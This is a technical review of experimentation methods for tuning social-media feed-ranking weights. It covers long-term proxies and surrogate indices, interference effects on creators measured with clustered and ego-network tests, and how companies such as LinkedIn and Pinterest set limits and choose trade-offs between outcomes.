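The standard search had no long-term results, so it could not correct its early ones. The drift was also artificial. Each effect grew towards its final size over about 15 days, at a speed that depended on two of the parameters. No effect faded after a promising start, and nothing new happened in the second month. The benchmarks support the design for drift that finishes within the long test, but not for the slower changes described at the workshop.

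### Tests that last four hours

A test can be as short as four hours, but its results then depend on the time of day. Comparing each arm with a control group removes only part of this variation, because a policy's effect also differs between morning and evening.

Feng and colleagues add time to the kernel. Two results from the same policy at times τ and τ′, in hours, have the correlation

exp(−2 sin²(π|τ − τ′|/24) / ℓ²),

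where ℓ controls how quickly the effect changes during the day. If ℓ is 1, the correlation is 0.61 for results four hours apart, 0.14 for results twelve hours apart and 1 for results a full day apart. The model can then estimate a policy's average effect over the day from a test that ran only in the evening.

On data from an Instagram experiment, the correction improved the likelihood of held-out results for 12 of the 13 engagement metrics that the paper lists. Likelihood measures both how accurate the predictions are and how realistic their uncertainty is. Mean squared error, which measures only accuracy, improved for only six. The main benefit was apparently better estimates of uncertainty, which are needed to choose what to test next.

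### How a poor proxy misleads the model

A two-day measurement of an outcome is a *proxy* for its long-run value. Click rates, reshares and simulator results can also serve as proxies. Adding all of them to the joint model can make its predictions worse than using no proxies, a problem known as negative transfer.

The joint model uses one kernel for all outcomes. Suppose long-run visits depend mainly on the weight on comments, while clicks depend mainly on the weight on videos. If there are many click results and few long-run ones, the shared kernel will mostly fit the clicks. The model will then treat two policies that differ only in the comment weight as similar, even though their long-run effects are very different.

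Feng and colleagues' second model, the target-aware Gaussian process, gives each proxy its own kernel. It predicts the long-run outcome as

f_L(x) = g(x) + w₁f₁(x) + … + w_S f_S(x).

Each f_s is a separate model of one proxy, and g is another Gaussian process that models what the proxies miss. To set the weights w, the software leaves out each long-run result in turn and checks how well the others predict it. It also pulls each weight towards zero unless its proxy helps. If no proxy helps, only g remains, an ordinary model of the long-run results.

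In one real experiment at Meta, the joint model showed negative transfer and the target-aware model did not. In simulations, though, the target-aware model predicted held-out results slightly better than the joint model on a retrieval problem and worse on a video-playback problem. Its proxies can also be tested only against the long-run results available. If those results cover two weeks, a proxy that tracks outcomes in the second week but not in the sixth month will keep its weight.

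### The surrogate index

To estimate longer-term effects, a platform can use data on what past users went on to do. The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed combining several short-term measurements into a *surrogate index*. Using people whose long-term outcome Y is already known, a team fits a model that predicts Y from their short-term behaviour S and background X. It then applies the model to everyone in a new test. The difference in average prediction between the two arms is the estimated long-term effect.

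*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions behind this estimate. The first is that assignment in the test is as good as random, which an A/B test ensures. The second, *comparability*, is that the same short-term behaviour predicts the same long-term outcome in the old data and the new test. The third, *surrogacy*, is that once S and X are known, the arm a person was in gives no further information about Y. Surrogacy roughly means that the whole long-term effect passes through the short-term measurements and that nothing unmeasured affects both S and Y.

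The last condition is hard to meet on a feed. Suppose people who write one more comment a week are active on 0.4 more days a month half a year later, but half of this difference exists only because sociable people both comment more and visit more. The index then predicts that a policy adding 0.5 comments a week will add 0.2 active days a month, when the true gain through comments is 0.1. If the policy also causes more quarrels, and the irritation reduces activity by 0.15 days without showing up in any short-term measurement, the true effect is a loss of 0.05 days. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) calls such a reversal the surrogate paradox and warns that hidden common causes lead the index to overestimate long-term effects.

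The index can work well for a temporary treatment. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), the index's estimates after the first month were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* cites that study as an example of a marketing campaign, where the treatment is short and the team wants to know its later effects. New ranking weights stay in place and keep affecting people after the measurements end, so the index misses part of their effect.

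The WeChat method instead predicts each week's behaviour from the weeks before, separately for each arm, and uses each prediction to make the next. Across two tests, this cut bias by 59.8% compared with two simpler forecasts. In the 20-week test, the method needed eight to ten weeks of data for its main results. Its bias was 0.05 to 0.16, against about 0.27 for extending the average effect so far, but its mean squared error was higher (0.14 to 0.23, against about 0.10). The method predicted a decline that the simple extension missed, but its forecasts for individual weeks were much noisier.

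### Lessons from archives of past tests

A platform with many past experiments can check which proxies would have led to good decisions. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, did this with 1,098 arms from 200 tests of Netflix's personalisation algorithms. They predicted an outcome's 63-day average from its values on the first 14 days.

Of the arms that a team would have launched using the index, 79% also had a significant gain by direct measurement. The team would have launched 65% of the arms with such a gain and none with a significant loss. Zhang and colleagues argue that a team could make up for the missed gains by running about 50% more tests, which two-week tests would easily allow.

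They also put the agreement between the two methods at about 95%, which seems too high. The index found no significant effect in 86.5% of arms and direct measurement found none in 79%, so the two can have agreed in at most 92.5%. A rule that never found an effect would have agreed with direct measurement in 79% of arms. The 63-day average also includes the 14 days that the index uses, which makes it easier to predict than behaviour in the third month alone.

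Netflix used the early value of the outcome itself as its proxy. The workshop's participants generally found this simple choice hard to improve on. It is less useful when the outcome barely moves in two weeks or is very noisy, and a team then has to consider other metrics. *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2023) treats choosing a proxy as a trade-off between how accurately the proxy predicts the long-term effect and how easily a short test can detect a change in the proxy.

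Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, combine the two in one number, the correlation between a proxy's measured effect and the true long-term effect:

quality = ρ / √(1 + noise variance / variance of true proxy effects).

Here ρ is the correlation between the true effects. The noise shrinks as a test gets larger, so the best proxy depends on the size of the test. In this invented example, the noise variance of proxy A in the small test is eight times the variance of its true effects, and that of proxy B is half:

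| Proxy | ρ | Quality in a small test | Quality in a test 16 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.49 |

B is better for the small test and A for the large one. Tripuraneni and colleagues built a weighted combination of three proxies that adapts to test size and evaluated it on 307 tests of a recommender at Google. It agreed with decisions based on the long-term metric more often than any single proxy or an earlier combination did, but its quality was only 0.30. Assuming effects are normally distributed and average zero, the paper's formula implies that a proxy of that quality gets the sign of the long-term effect right about 60% of the time. Many of the errors would involve effects close to zero, but a single short test may still reveal little about the long term.

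Correlations between a proxy and a long-term metric across archived experiments can also mislead. Each test measures both on the same people, so an arm that happens to get keener users will look good on both. The two would be correlated even if none of the experiments had any effect. Researchers at Google and Netflix have developed ways to remove this shared error, and Meta builds its long-term predictions from variation created by experiments, according to Sigerson and colleagues.

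Removing the shared error can make proxies harder to rank. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) gives an example in which the true covariance with the long-term metric is 1.0 for proxy A and 0.8 for proxy B. Shared error adds 1.0 to A and 0.4 to B, so the observed values are 2.0 and 1.2. Subtracting the error gives the correct values on average, but it shrinks the gap from 0.8 to 0.2 without reducing the uncertainty from having few experiments. A team would then need 16 times as many experiments to rank the two proxies as reliably as before.

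Provenzano studied 69 candidate proxies in 262 experiments at the online fashion retailer Zalando. In simulations based on those experiments, the uncorrected method ordered 82% of pairs of proxies correctly, while the strongest correction ordered only 64% correctly. A mild correction, which removed only the noise in the proxy itself, reached 85%. Leaving in the shared error helped because it was largest for the proxies that tracked the long-term metric best. On a feed where clickbait raises clicks and lowers retention, the shared error could make the ordering worse, and removing it would help.

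A proxy that did well on old tests may also fail on new ones. Sigerson and colleagues warn against applying an index learned from notification tests to ranking tests. They also mention a team that finds that activity after seven days predicts activity after 60 days well, and then sends everyone a notification every seven days. This raises seven-day activity, but seven-day activity no longer predicts 60-day activity. A search over ranking weights carries a similar risk, since it looks for the policies that raise the proxy most.

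### Bias that adds up over many launches

Some bias is acceptable in a single decision if it makes the measurement much more precise. In *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Long-Term Experimentation*, Ting and Hung (2025) ask whether this still holds when a team makes hundreds of decisions with the same biased metric.

The model has one parameter, x, whose best value is 0. The objective falls short of its maximum by ½rx², where r sets how steeply the objective falls as x moves away from 0. Each experiment tests moving x one step up or down, and the team launches the move if the measured gain exceeds c standard errors. Because of noise, some launches move x away from 0. Over time, x drifts towards 0 and then keeps fluctuating around it with variance V.

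Now let the team use a proxy that improves the ratio of signal to noise by a factor γ, but is highest at x = μ instead of 0. The expected shortfall in the true objective becomes

½r(μ² + V/γ).

Suppose V is 100 and the proxy doubles the signal-to-noise ratio. If the proxy's peak is five steps from the true one, the term in brackets is 25 + 50 = 75, better than the 100 without a proxy. If the peak is ten steps away, the term is 100 + 50 = 150, which is worse. Doubling the bias quadruples its contribution to the term, while what noise adds grows only in proportion to the noise.

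A proxy that helps at first can therefore become harmful as measurement improves. If larger tests cut V to 20, the proxy with a peak five steps away gives 25 + 10 = 35, which is worse than measuring the objective directly. Ting and Hung draw a similar lesson about the standard for launching. In their example, launching only results significant at the 5% level takes twice as long to approach the best setting as using a 40% level. But by their formula for the final shortfall, the 5% rule ends up about half as far below the maximum. Teams should therefore be lenient with a new system and become stricter as it matures.

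In this model, bias that only shrinks every effect by the same factor doesn't move the peak, so it is harmless as long as the signal-to-noise ratio improves. Early measurements of daily users might be biased in this way, if the effect on day 14 is 28% of the final effect for every policy.

Ting and Hung's model has no constraints, however, and shrinkage matters when a metric has a limit. If a team will accept an eventual loss of 1% of daily users, the limit on day 14 should be 0.28%. A team that applies the 1% limit to day-14 results could accept a policy that eventually loses more than 3% of daily users.

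### When short and long tests disagree on the sign

Workshop participants largely agreed that effects rarely change sign. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 2012 Microsoft paper whose authors couldn't find a single experiment that went from a significant effect in one direction to a significant effect in the other. They also list exceptions, including these three:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
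|---|---|---|
| Facebook sends only the more relevant notifications | Time spent falls | Time spent is higher than in the control group after a year |
| YouTube lowers the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time is down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time has recovered by three months and exceeds that of a comparison group |
| Facebook removes several quality terms from the ranking formula for some users | Impressions are up about 0.4% after a month | Overall activity is lower after two years |

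They give no effect sizes for the notification test or for the later results of the other two tests. The pattern still matters for tuning, because participants considered reversals more common in pricing, aggressive charging in games, and changes to content quality signals. A low rate of reversals across all experiments is therefore weak evidence that they will be rare in a search that can change the weight on clickbait.

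In the first two cases, a short test with a strict limit would have rejected a change that turned out well. For example, YouTube's 0.5% fall in watch time would have exceeded a 0.4% limit. In the third case, a search that maximised impressions over a month would have reduced the weights on quality.

Reversals may also be more common than they appear in the record. Teams usually stop tests with very bad early results, so nobody learns whether the results would have improved. But companies and researchers are more likely to publish a surprising reversal than an effect that stayed the same. Sigerson and colleagues say there is little systematic public evidence on how effects develop over time.

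YouTube's switch in 2012 from maximising clicks to maximising a mix of clicks and watch time is a related case. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that clicks fell in the short term and retention rose in the long term. The loss was in a proxy (clicks) and the gain was in the company's actual goal (retention), so no single outcome changed sign.

### What two weeks cannot cover

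A two-week test misses anyone who doesn't open the app during those two weeks. People who open it once a month may react differently from regular users, and reweighting the results can't show how a group absent from the test would react. This matters most for outcomes such as monthly active users, which depend heavily on occasional visitors.

The system also changes after the test. Prediction models retrain on what people do under the new weights, and other teams launch their own changes, so the effect of the weights six months later depends partly on how the rest of the feed has changed. Even a long experiment may not isolate the effect of the weights, because many long experiments, such as holdouts, compare an old version with one that engineers keep updating.

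Sigerson and colleagues conclude that a platform needs at least some long-run experiments to validate any index, and that even a few are very useful. Those experiments usually assign individual users, so most of a creator's audience stays on the old ranking. The creator then has little reason to change what they post until the platform launches the new weights for everyone.

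## Measuring effects on creators and on the platform as a whole

New ranking weights change how much attention and feedback people get for their posts. If creators get fewer comments under a policy, some may post less, which leaves their followers with less to see no matter which policy ranks the followers' feeds. Ecosystem outcomes include how much creators post, how evenly viewers spread their attention among creators, and what other users see as a result.

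An A/B test that randomises viewers can measure part of a policy's effect on creators. It records whose posts the viewers in each arm saw, so a team can tell whether the policy moves attention from small creators to large ones, but it doesn't measure how creators respond.

### Why a viewer test misses creators' responses

Suppose 1% of viewers get a policy that makes them write 10% more comments. A creator who normally receives 1,000 comments a month gets 10 of them from these viewers. Under the new policy they write 11, so the creator's total rises by 0.1%, to 1,001. After a full launch, the creator would receive 1,100 comments, a rise of 10%. If creators post 0.2% more for every 1% increase in comments, posting rises by 0.02% during the test and by 2% after the launch.

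The test can't detect even the 0.02%, because it compares people in the new policy's arm with people in the baseline arm, and creators in both arms receive the same extra comments. A larger test doesn't help, because with half of all viewers on the new policy, every creator receives 5% more comments and posts 1% more, so the difference between the arms is still zero. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (Su and Yan, 2026), a LinkedIn paper, therefore describes this as a problem of identification as well as statistical power.

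The cause is *interference*, which occurs when one user's assignment changes another user's outcomes. Interference can make a constraint useless. Suppose a policy cuts comments by 10%, and posting eventually falls by 2% as a result. A viewer test will show no change in posting, so the policy will pass a constraint that limits the decline in posting to 1%.

A platform could instead switch everyone back and forth between two policies. Su and Yan reject this design for measuring effects on creators, because posting habits take days to change and carry over from one period into the next.

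### Randomising clusters of connected users

Another solution is to group people into clusters that interact mostly among themselves, and give everyone in a cluster the same policy. A creator then gets more of their feedback from viewers on one policy. *Network experimentation at scale* (Karrer, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes Facebook's system for such tests, which can also randomise individual users alongside the clusters for comparison.

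One two-week test changed the reply buttons on Facebook Stories, so that viewers had to tap once more to see all the emojis. It didn't change any ranking weights, but it shows how much a viewer test can miss. The table gives the effects with 95% margins of error, in percentage points:

| Outcome | Individual users randomised | Clusters randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Emoji replies sent by viewers | −23.6% (± 0.2) | −23.8% (± 0.7) |
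| Emoji replies received by creators | +0.7% (± 2.4) | −6.4% (± 0.9) |
| Creators who received any feedback | −0.21% (± 0.08) | −1.16% (± 0.21) |
| Daily active creators | −0.17% (± 0.07) | −0.25% (± 0.18) |

Viewers reacted the same way in both designs, but only the clustered test showed that creators were receiving fewer emojis. The evidence about posting is weaker. The individual test also showed a small fall in active creators, perhaps because the new buttons directly affected people's own posting. Of the two groups with the new buttons, the clustered group had 0.18% (± 0.14) fewer active creators.

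Clustering also left a large bias. Only about 40% of interactions took place within a cluster, so creators still received many replies from people with the old buttons. At full launch, replies received would fall by about as much as replies sent, since every reply sent is also a reply received. In the clustered test, replies to creators fell by only about a quarter as much. If creators respond in proportion to the drop in replies, the loss of active creators due to missing feedback would be nearly four times as large after a full launch as in the test.

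Larger clusters keep more interactions inside but leave fewer units to randomise, which makes the results noisier. Facebook's jobs team tested a ranking change that boosted jobs with few applications by randomising commuting zones, of which there are fewer than 20,000 in the world. Applications to jobs that had none before rose by 49.7% (± 17.8). When the team randomised individual users instead, the measured gain was 71.8% (± 5.1). This was an overestimate because treated users applied to these jobs first, which left fewer jobs without applications for the control group.

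In the commuting-zone test, employers were also 17.0% (± 15.7) more likely to post another job, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 33%. The ranking change probably helped, but the estimate is too imprecise to check against a threshold such as a 5% gain.

### Tests built around single members

Clustering works poorly on a densely connected network. When LinkedIn divided its members into 10,000 clusters of equal size, on average only 20% of a member's connections were in the same cluster. Saint-Jacques, Varshney and colleagues therefore built small clusters around selected members, called egos (*Using Ego-Clusters to Measure Network Effects at LinkedIn*, 2019). LinkedIn gives the new policy to the contacts of half the egos and the baseline to the contacts of the other half. It can keep all the egos on the baseline, so that any difference between the two groups of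 egos comes from their contacts' treatment.

Two egos often share a contact, who can be assigned only one policy. Suppose 20% of each ego's contacts fall outside the ego's cluster, and half of those contacts have the new policy. Then 90% of contacts have the new policy for egos in the treatment group, compared with 10% for egos in the control group. If egos respond in proportion to the share of their contacts with the new policy, the test measures about 80% of the full effect.

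With this design, a test with about 200,000 egos requires LinkedIn to assign policies to 10 million members. Such a test could reliably detect effects on egos' sessions of about 1.5% or more, or 1% or more with a more careful assignment of egos.

An early test with about 80,000 egos shows why this kind of test may be worth running. A new feed algorithm reduced viewers' own engagement by 5% but raised likes, comments and reshares by 16%. A rule that engagement could fall by no more than 1% would have ruled it out. Yet engagement rose by 3.1% among egos whose contacts had the new algorithm (p = 0.03), presumably because the egos saw more posts shared by those contacts. The viewer test missed this benefit, although the 5% fall and the 3.1% rise can't be added to get a net effect because they come from separate tests.

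Another test moved attention from creators who already received a lot of feedback to those who received little. Egos became 0.3% more likely to post and 1% more likely to like something, both with p = 0.09. The posting result implies a 95% interval from about −0.05% to 0.65%, so it's unclear whether posting rose. Saint-Jacques and colleagues advise LinkedIn's teams to take p-values below 0.1 seriously because the samples are small, but this threshold also produces more false positives.

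Su and Yan's newer version starts with many more creators and improves the clusters step by step:

1. Randomly assign creators to the two policies.
2. Give each viewer the policy of the group of creators whose posts they see more often.
3. Remove the creators who get the most views from people on the wrong policy.
4. Reassign the viewers and repeat.

After five rounds, the share of views from people on the wrong policy fell from 30.0% to 17.5%. Dropping every creator above a 20% cap removed 85% of creators but reduced the share only to 28.7%, because the dropped creators' viewers were still watching the remaining creators. The 42% reduction in these results is smaller than the threefold reduction in the paper's headline claim.

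The team can correct for the remaining overlap with a formula. With 17.5% of views on the wrong policy in each group, creators in one group get 82.5% of their views from people on the new policy, and creators in the other get 17.5%. The difference is 65 percentage points, so the team divides the measured effect and its standard error by 0.65. A gain of 0.65% with a standard error of 0.20 points becomes a gain of 1% with a standard error of 0.31 points. The correction removes bias but adds no information, and it assumes that creators respond in proportion to the share of their views that comes from people on the new policy.

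The new group contained 1.83 million creators, about a third of those on LinkedIn's feed, and 35.7 million viewers. If the baseline group is as large, a single comparison uses about two-thirds of all creators. The design also excludes the 0.1% of creators with the largest audiences. Su and Yan reweight the results to represent all creators, but reweighting can't show how an excluded group would respond. LinkedIn used the method in a 14-day test of a ranking change meant to bring creators more feedback. Su and Yan report significant gains in creators' activity and retention but don't say how large they were.

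### Merging two rankings in one feed

A platform can also randomise creators instead of viewers. In the simplest version, it scores posts from 1% of creators with the new policy and everyone else's with the baseline. This exaggerates the effect of a boost, because the boosted posts compete with unboosted ones, whereas after a full launch the competing posts would be boosted too.

*A Counterfactual Framework for Seller-Side A/B Testing on Marketplaces* (Ha-Thuc, Dutta and colleagues, 2020) avoids this on Facebook Marketplace by ranking all items twice, once under each policy. An item from the treated 1% of sellers takes the position it would have if the new policy applied to every item. An item from the control 1% takes its baseline position, and the remaining items fill the other places. For example, a treated seller's item might rank sixth under the baseline, first if the new policy applied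 only to that seller, and third if it applied to everyone. The merged ranking puts it third.

Facebook tested a rule that moved up to four items from new sellers near the top of the list. The share of sellers who received at least one message in a day rose by about 2.5%. Midway through the test, Facebook launched the rule for the other 98% of sellers, and the measured gain stayed about the same. This is good evidence that the test had predicted the effect of a full launch on this outcome.

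Two items can be assigned the same position, but this is rare with small groups. The top ten contain items from both 1% groups less than 1% of the time, and even if the two rankings were unrelated, only about a tenth of those cases would produce a conflict. The method works with several policies as long as the test groups together contain no more than 30% of sellers, which allows 30 groups of 1%. Each policy needs its own ranking of all items, but when the policies differ only in their weights, this takes little computation because every ranking can use the same predictions.

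Wang and Ba (2023), in *Producer-Side Experiments Based on Counterfactual Interleaving Designs for Online Recommender Systems*, point out that groups of 1% are too small for many platforms. *A/B Testing for Recommender Systems in a Two-sided Marketplace* (2021) proposes a version with larger groups, which clash more often. Wang and Ba show that settling the clashes by coin toss can bias the result. If 5% of creators have the new policy and 95% have the baseline, the few treated posts that belong at the top often lose their places to the many baseline posts. Wang and Ba's method gives the smaller group a better chance of keeping its places.

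Merging also leaves viewers with a mostly unchanged ranking, so the test doesn't measure whether a wholly new feed would change how long they stay or how much they comment. On Marketplace, separate tests on buyers and sellers gave similar changes in the number of messages, so this omission may matter little there. It would matter more for a policy meant to start conversations across the whole feed.

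### Modelling the competition for exposure

A team can also run the simple creator-side test and correct the result with a model. Zhan, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference*, do this for promoted videos, where the platform picks one video at a time from a set of candidates. Their model gives the probability that it shows video k as

exp(aₖ + wₖbₖ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ + wⱼbⱼ).

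Here aₖ is the video's score under the old algorithm, bₖ is what the new algorithm adds, and wₖ is 1 if the video's creator is in the treatment group and 0 otherwise. The sum covers all the candidates.

Suppose two videos have equal scores and the new algorithm would add 0.24 to either score. If only one creator is in the treatment group, the platform shows that creator's video 56% of the time and the other video 44% of the time. Comparing the two would suggest that the new algorithm increases exposure by 27%. After a full launch, both scores rise by 0.24 and each video appears half the time, so the true effect on exposure is zero.

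A second model predicts how a given viewer will respond to a given video. The team estimates both models from the test and then calculates the results with every w set to 1 and with every w set to 0.

Zhan and colleagues checked the method on Weixin Channels, WeChat's short-video service, over eight days in 2024. They divided viewers and the creators of about a million videos into three separate markets. The first ran the ordinary creator-side test, the second used only the new algorithm, and the third used only the old algorithm. In the first market, treated videos made up half of the total but got 56% of exposures. They also reached different kinds of viewers.

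On one of three engagement outcomes, the simple comparison showed a significant gain, while the two separate markets showed a significant loss. The model's estimate had the same sign and about the same size as the result from the separate markets. A team that used the simple comparison might have launched the worse algorithm.

The correction needs no more users than an ordinary creator-side test, whereas separate markets leave each viewer with fewer videos to choose from. The model can correct estimates of who gets attention and how viewers respond, but it takes the supply of videos as given, so it can't predict whether creators will post more. Because a feed shows many posts at once, the model would also need to cover how they compete.

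### A sleep campaign that kept people up

Interference can also come from the prediction models, because they are trained on data from all users together. *Seller-Side Experiments under Interference Induced by Feedback Loops in Two-Sided Platforms* (2024) studies this problem in creator-side tests. A field experiment shows how strongly a recommender may respond to the data produced by a small change in scores.

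*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a campaign on a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. In spring 2022, the platform had 28 celebrities record short videos telling people to go to sleep. For a random 10% of users, it added a constant to these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. The boost stopped once a user received one reminder. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

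About 18% of the treated group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. During the campaign week, the treated group's use of the app between 1 and 5 a.m. rose by 14.75%, and their total use rose by 2.18%. Total use was still up by 0.8–1.0% in the following six weeks, and late-night use was up by 3.6% in the eighth week. Luo and colleagues count each user's eight campaign days as independent observations, which makes the results look more precise than they are. Even if the eight days together carried only as much information as one, both increases in the campaign week would still be significant.

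The mix of recommended videos also changed. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of recommendations going to games was 3.9% higher than in the control group, and the share going to books was 2.4% lower. Luo and colleagues think some users had been getting fewer celebrity videos than they wanted, and that the reminders helped the recommender detect this and show them more, along with other content popular with the same audience. It fits this explanation that recommendations shifted most towards categories this audience already watched. However, the study can't fully rule out that the celebrities simply made the app more appealing.

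The control group's feeds may have changed too, because both groups' behaviour trains the same models. Luo and colleagues therefore treat their estimates as lower bounds. With only 10% of users treated, this effect was probably small during the test, but it could be larger after a full launch. The study doesn't report whether creators of games videos posted more or creators of book videos posted less.

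### Constraints or a final check

A search over ranking weights tests 8 to 64 policies in a round. LinkedIn's ego design could detect a 1% change in sessions with 200,000 egos divided between two policies. The table shows what happens if the same egos are divided equally among more policies. The last column gives the chance that a policy with no true effect appears to break a 1% limit.

| Policies, including the baseline | Egos per policy | Smallest detectable change | Chance of a false violation |
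|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100,000 | 1% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 25,000 | 2% | 8% |
| 64 | 3,125 | 5.7% | 31% |

A constraint on posting would be even harder to check. The standard deviation of posting among LinkedIn members was about six times the average, compared with 1.2 times for engagement. A Gaussian process would reduce the noise and might show how creators respond to one or two weights, but it is unlikely to do so for ten or twenty in a few rounds of experiments.

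Merged rankings are the closest fit for a search over ranking weights, because 30 groups of sellers can share one test. On a platform as large as Facebook, they could support a constraint on how many creators receive any feedback, if the limit is a few percent. They work less well for a limit on total posting, because they don't measure changes in how viewers use the feed as a whole.

For most platforms, then, estimates of creators' responses are precise enough only for a final check on one or two policies. During the search, a team can constrain something that a viewer test measures well, such as the number of comments that go to creators who rarely get any. In Facebook's jobs test, a count like this was biased by nearly half. A clustered test of the final policy can reveal such a bias and measure how much creators' behaviour changes with the count, which helps the team choose a better limit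 for the next search.

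## How decision-makers set limits and choose between trade-offs

Companies have published four ways of deciding how much of one outcome to give up for another. They differ in what people have to decide and when.

| Method | What people decide | When they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | How far a protected outcome may fall | Before the search |
| Menu | Which point on an estimated frontier to use | After seeing the estimates |
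| Paired comparisons | Which of two results they prefer, many times over | Between rounds of tests |
| Single long-term metric | Which metric represents the company's goal | Before collecting the data |

### A limit fixed in advance

A job advert on LinkedIn gets some free service before the employer has to pay to promote it. A smaller allowance leads more employers to pay, but it can also make it harder for job seekers to find jobs they want. LinkedIn set the allowance by maximising a measure of employers' payments subject to a limit on the fall in job seekers' engagement (Wu and Yan, 2026, *Personalizing Marketplace Policies with Competing Objectives and Constrained Experiments*). The problem has the same form as tuning a feed, although the allowance isn't a ranking weight.

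Business stakeholders set the limit, and the method takes it as given:

1. For each type of job, estimate how a smaller allowance would change payments and engagement.
2. Put the half of jobs with the larger payment gains at the top of a list, in order of those gains. Order the other half by how little engagement they would lose.
3. Give the smallest allowances to jobs at the top and the most generous ones to jobs at the bottom.
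4. Add up the predicted changes in engagement. If the total breaks the limit, make the allowances for lower-ranked jobs more generous until it doesn't.

The estimates came from a clustered experiment that compared only two allowances. Wu and Yan assumed that effects are linear, so half the change in the allowance has half the effect.

LinkedIn's team considered three candidate policies. The conservative one offered a small gain and hardly reduced engagement. The recommended one offered the largest gain possible within the limit on engagement loss. The team rejected the aggressive one because it exceeded that limit, though its gain was larger. In a live test lasting several weeks, the recommended policy produced a statistically significant gain, about 90% of the predicted size, and engagement stayed within the limit. LinkedIn then launched it for all eligible jobs. For allowances that the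 original experiment hadn't covered, predicted and measured effects had a correlation of 0.85.

Wu and Yan argue for using a limit on practical grounds. Teams representing employers and job seekers couldn't agree on outcome weights beforehand, and stakeholders preferred a single recommendation to choosing from a frontier. If several teams each have an outcome to protect, each can set its own limit.

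But a binding limit implies an exchange rate, so the teams accepted one without discussing it. Wu and Yan withhold the absolute figures, so the numbers here are invented:

| Candidate | Payments | Engagement | Extra payments per extra point of engagement lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | +3% | −0.4% | 7.5 |
| Recommended | +5% | −1.0% | 3.3 |
| Aggressive | +6% | −1.5% | 2.0 |

A limit of 1% leads to the recommended policy, which is right for a company that wants between 2 and 3.3 points of payments for each point of engagement it gives up. A company that wants 5 points should choose the conservative policy, and one that would accept 1.5 should choose the aggressive one. Wu and Yan say only that stakeholders based the limit on "acceptable engagement risk", so it's unclear whether anyone had considered what the company would gain or lose with a slightly different limit.

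The method also trades some of the possible gain for stability. In simulations with added noise, it achieved about 8% less than an exact optimiser under the same limit, but noise changed the allowance assigned to a job less than half as often. The stability may be worth the loss on a platform where employers would notice their terms changing.

### A menu of trade-offs

A system at Pinterest, described in *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026), lets managers see the trade-offs before they choose. Pinterest's home feed ranks posts, called Pins, by a weighted sum in which two terms contribute almost 90% of the score. One predicts whether the user will save the Pin, and the other whether the user will see further Pins related to it. The system varies the weights on these two terms and leaves the others fixed.

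The team chose seven values for each weight, which made a grid of 49 combinations. On 1.25% of requests to load the feed, the system picked a combination at random and recorded what the user did. From 14 days of these records, a neural network learned to predict the chance of at least one save and the chance of at least one view of a related Pin. Its predictions depend on the user, the context and the combination of weights. For each request, the system uses the combination with the highest value of

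α × P(related-Pin view) + (1 − α) × P(save).

Suppose one combination of weights gives a 5% chance of a save and a 20% chance of a related-Pin view, while another gives 4% and 24%. The system uses the first if α is below 0.2 and the second if α is above 0.2. Managers set α, and the system chooses the weights for each request.

To draw the frontier, the team estimated the results of 25 values of α from another seven days of randomised requests. For each value, it averaged the outcomes of the requests where the random combination matched the policy's choice. One randomised request in 49 matches, or about one in 4,000 of all requests, so the method needs a very busy feed. The team discards dominated policies and shows managers the rest in a chart and a table. A manager can switch to another trade-off by changing one setting, α, without retraining anything.

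Pinterest tested three values of α for two weeks, each on 1% of the feed's traffic. The table compares the estimates with the live results:

| α | Saves: estimated | Saves: live | Related-Pin views: estimated | Related-Pin views: live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | +2.77% | +2.26% | −0.30% | −0.21% |
| 0.21 | +1.46% | +1.35% | +0.41% | −0.04% |
| 0.24 | +0.31% | +0.66% | +1.18% | +0.30% |

Zhou and colleagues report that the estimated and live changes correlate at 0.999 for saves and 0.986 for related-Pin views. Each correlation comes from only three points, and two unrelated sets of three numbers would reach 0.986 about 5% of the time. A high correlation also doesn't mean the estimates are the right size. At α = 0.24, the live gain in related-Pin views was only a quarter of the estimate.

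Such errors matter if managers choose from the chart. Zhou and colleagues say they tested only policies they expected to cause no loss in either outcome. The policy with α = 0.17 broke this rule even by their own estimate. A straight line fitted to the three results for related-Pin views suggests that an estimated gain of about 0.4% corresponds to no change in live use. A team could use a few live results in this way to correct the whole chart before choosing a policy from it.

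In another test, Pinterest used different values of α for frequent savers, other regular users and everyone else. For the last group, Pinterest estimated that one policy would increase saves by 3.12% and another by 0.70%, but in the live test saves fell by 1.42% and 2.44% respectively. The correlation for this group was still 0.929, because the estimates had put the three policies in the right order. The estimates were therefore good for predicting which way a change in α would move the results, but unreliable for predicting whether a policy would improve on the baseline.

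Choosing weights separately for each request appears to help. Pinterest's system, which does this, raised saves by 0.12% and related-Pin views by 0.21%. When Pinterest instead gave everyone the average of the weights the system had chosen, saves fell by 0.24% and related-Pin views rose by 0.07%.

A menu is most useful when priorities change often, because managers can see what they would give up with each option and switch quickly. Its main weakness is that managers may overlook outcomes the chart omits. Pinterest's offline estimates, for example, left out its main measure of engagement, the share of sessions with at least one important positive action. In the live test, that share changed by −0.09% at α = 0.17 and +0.13% at α = 0.24. The estimates also cover only immediate responses, and they count a request with 200 saves the same as a request with one. Because the sweep varies α in a weighted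 sum, it can also miss policies where the frontier bends inward.

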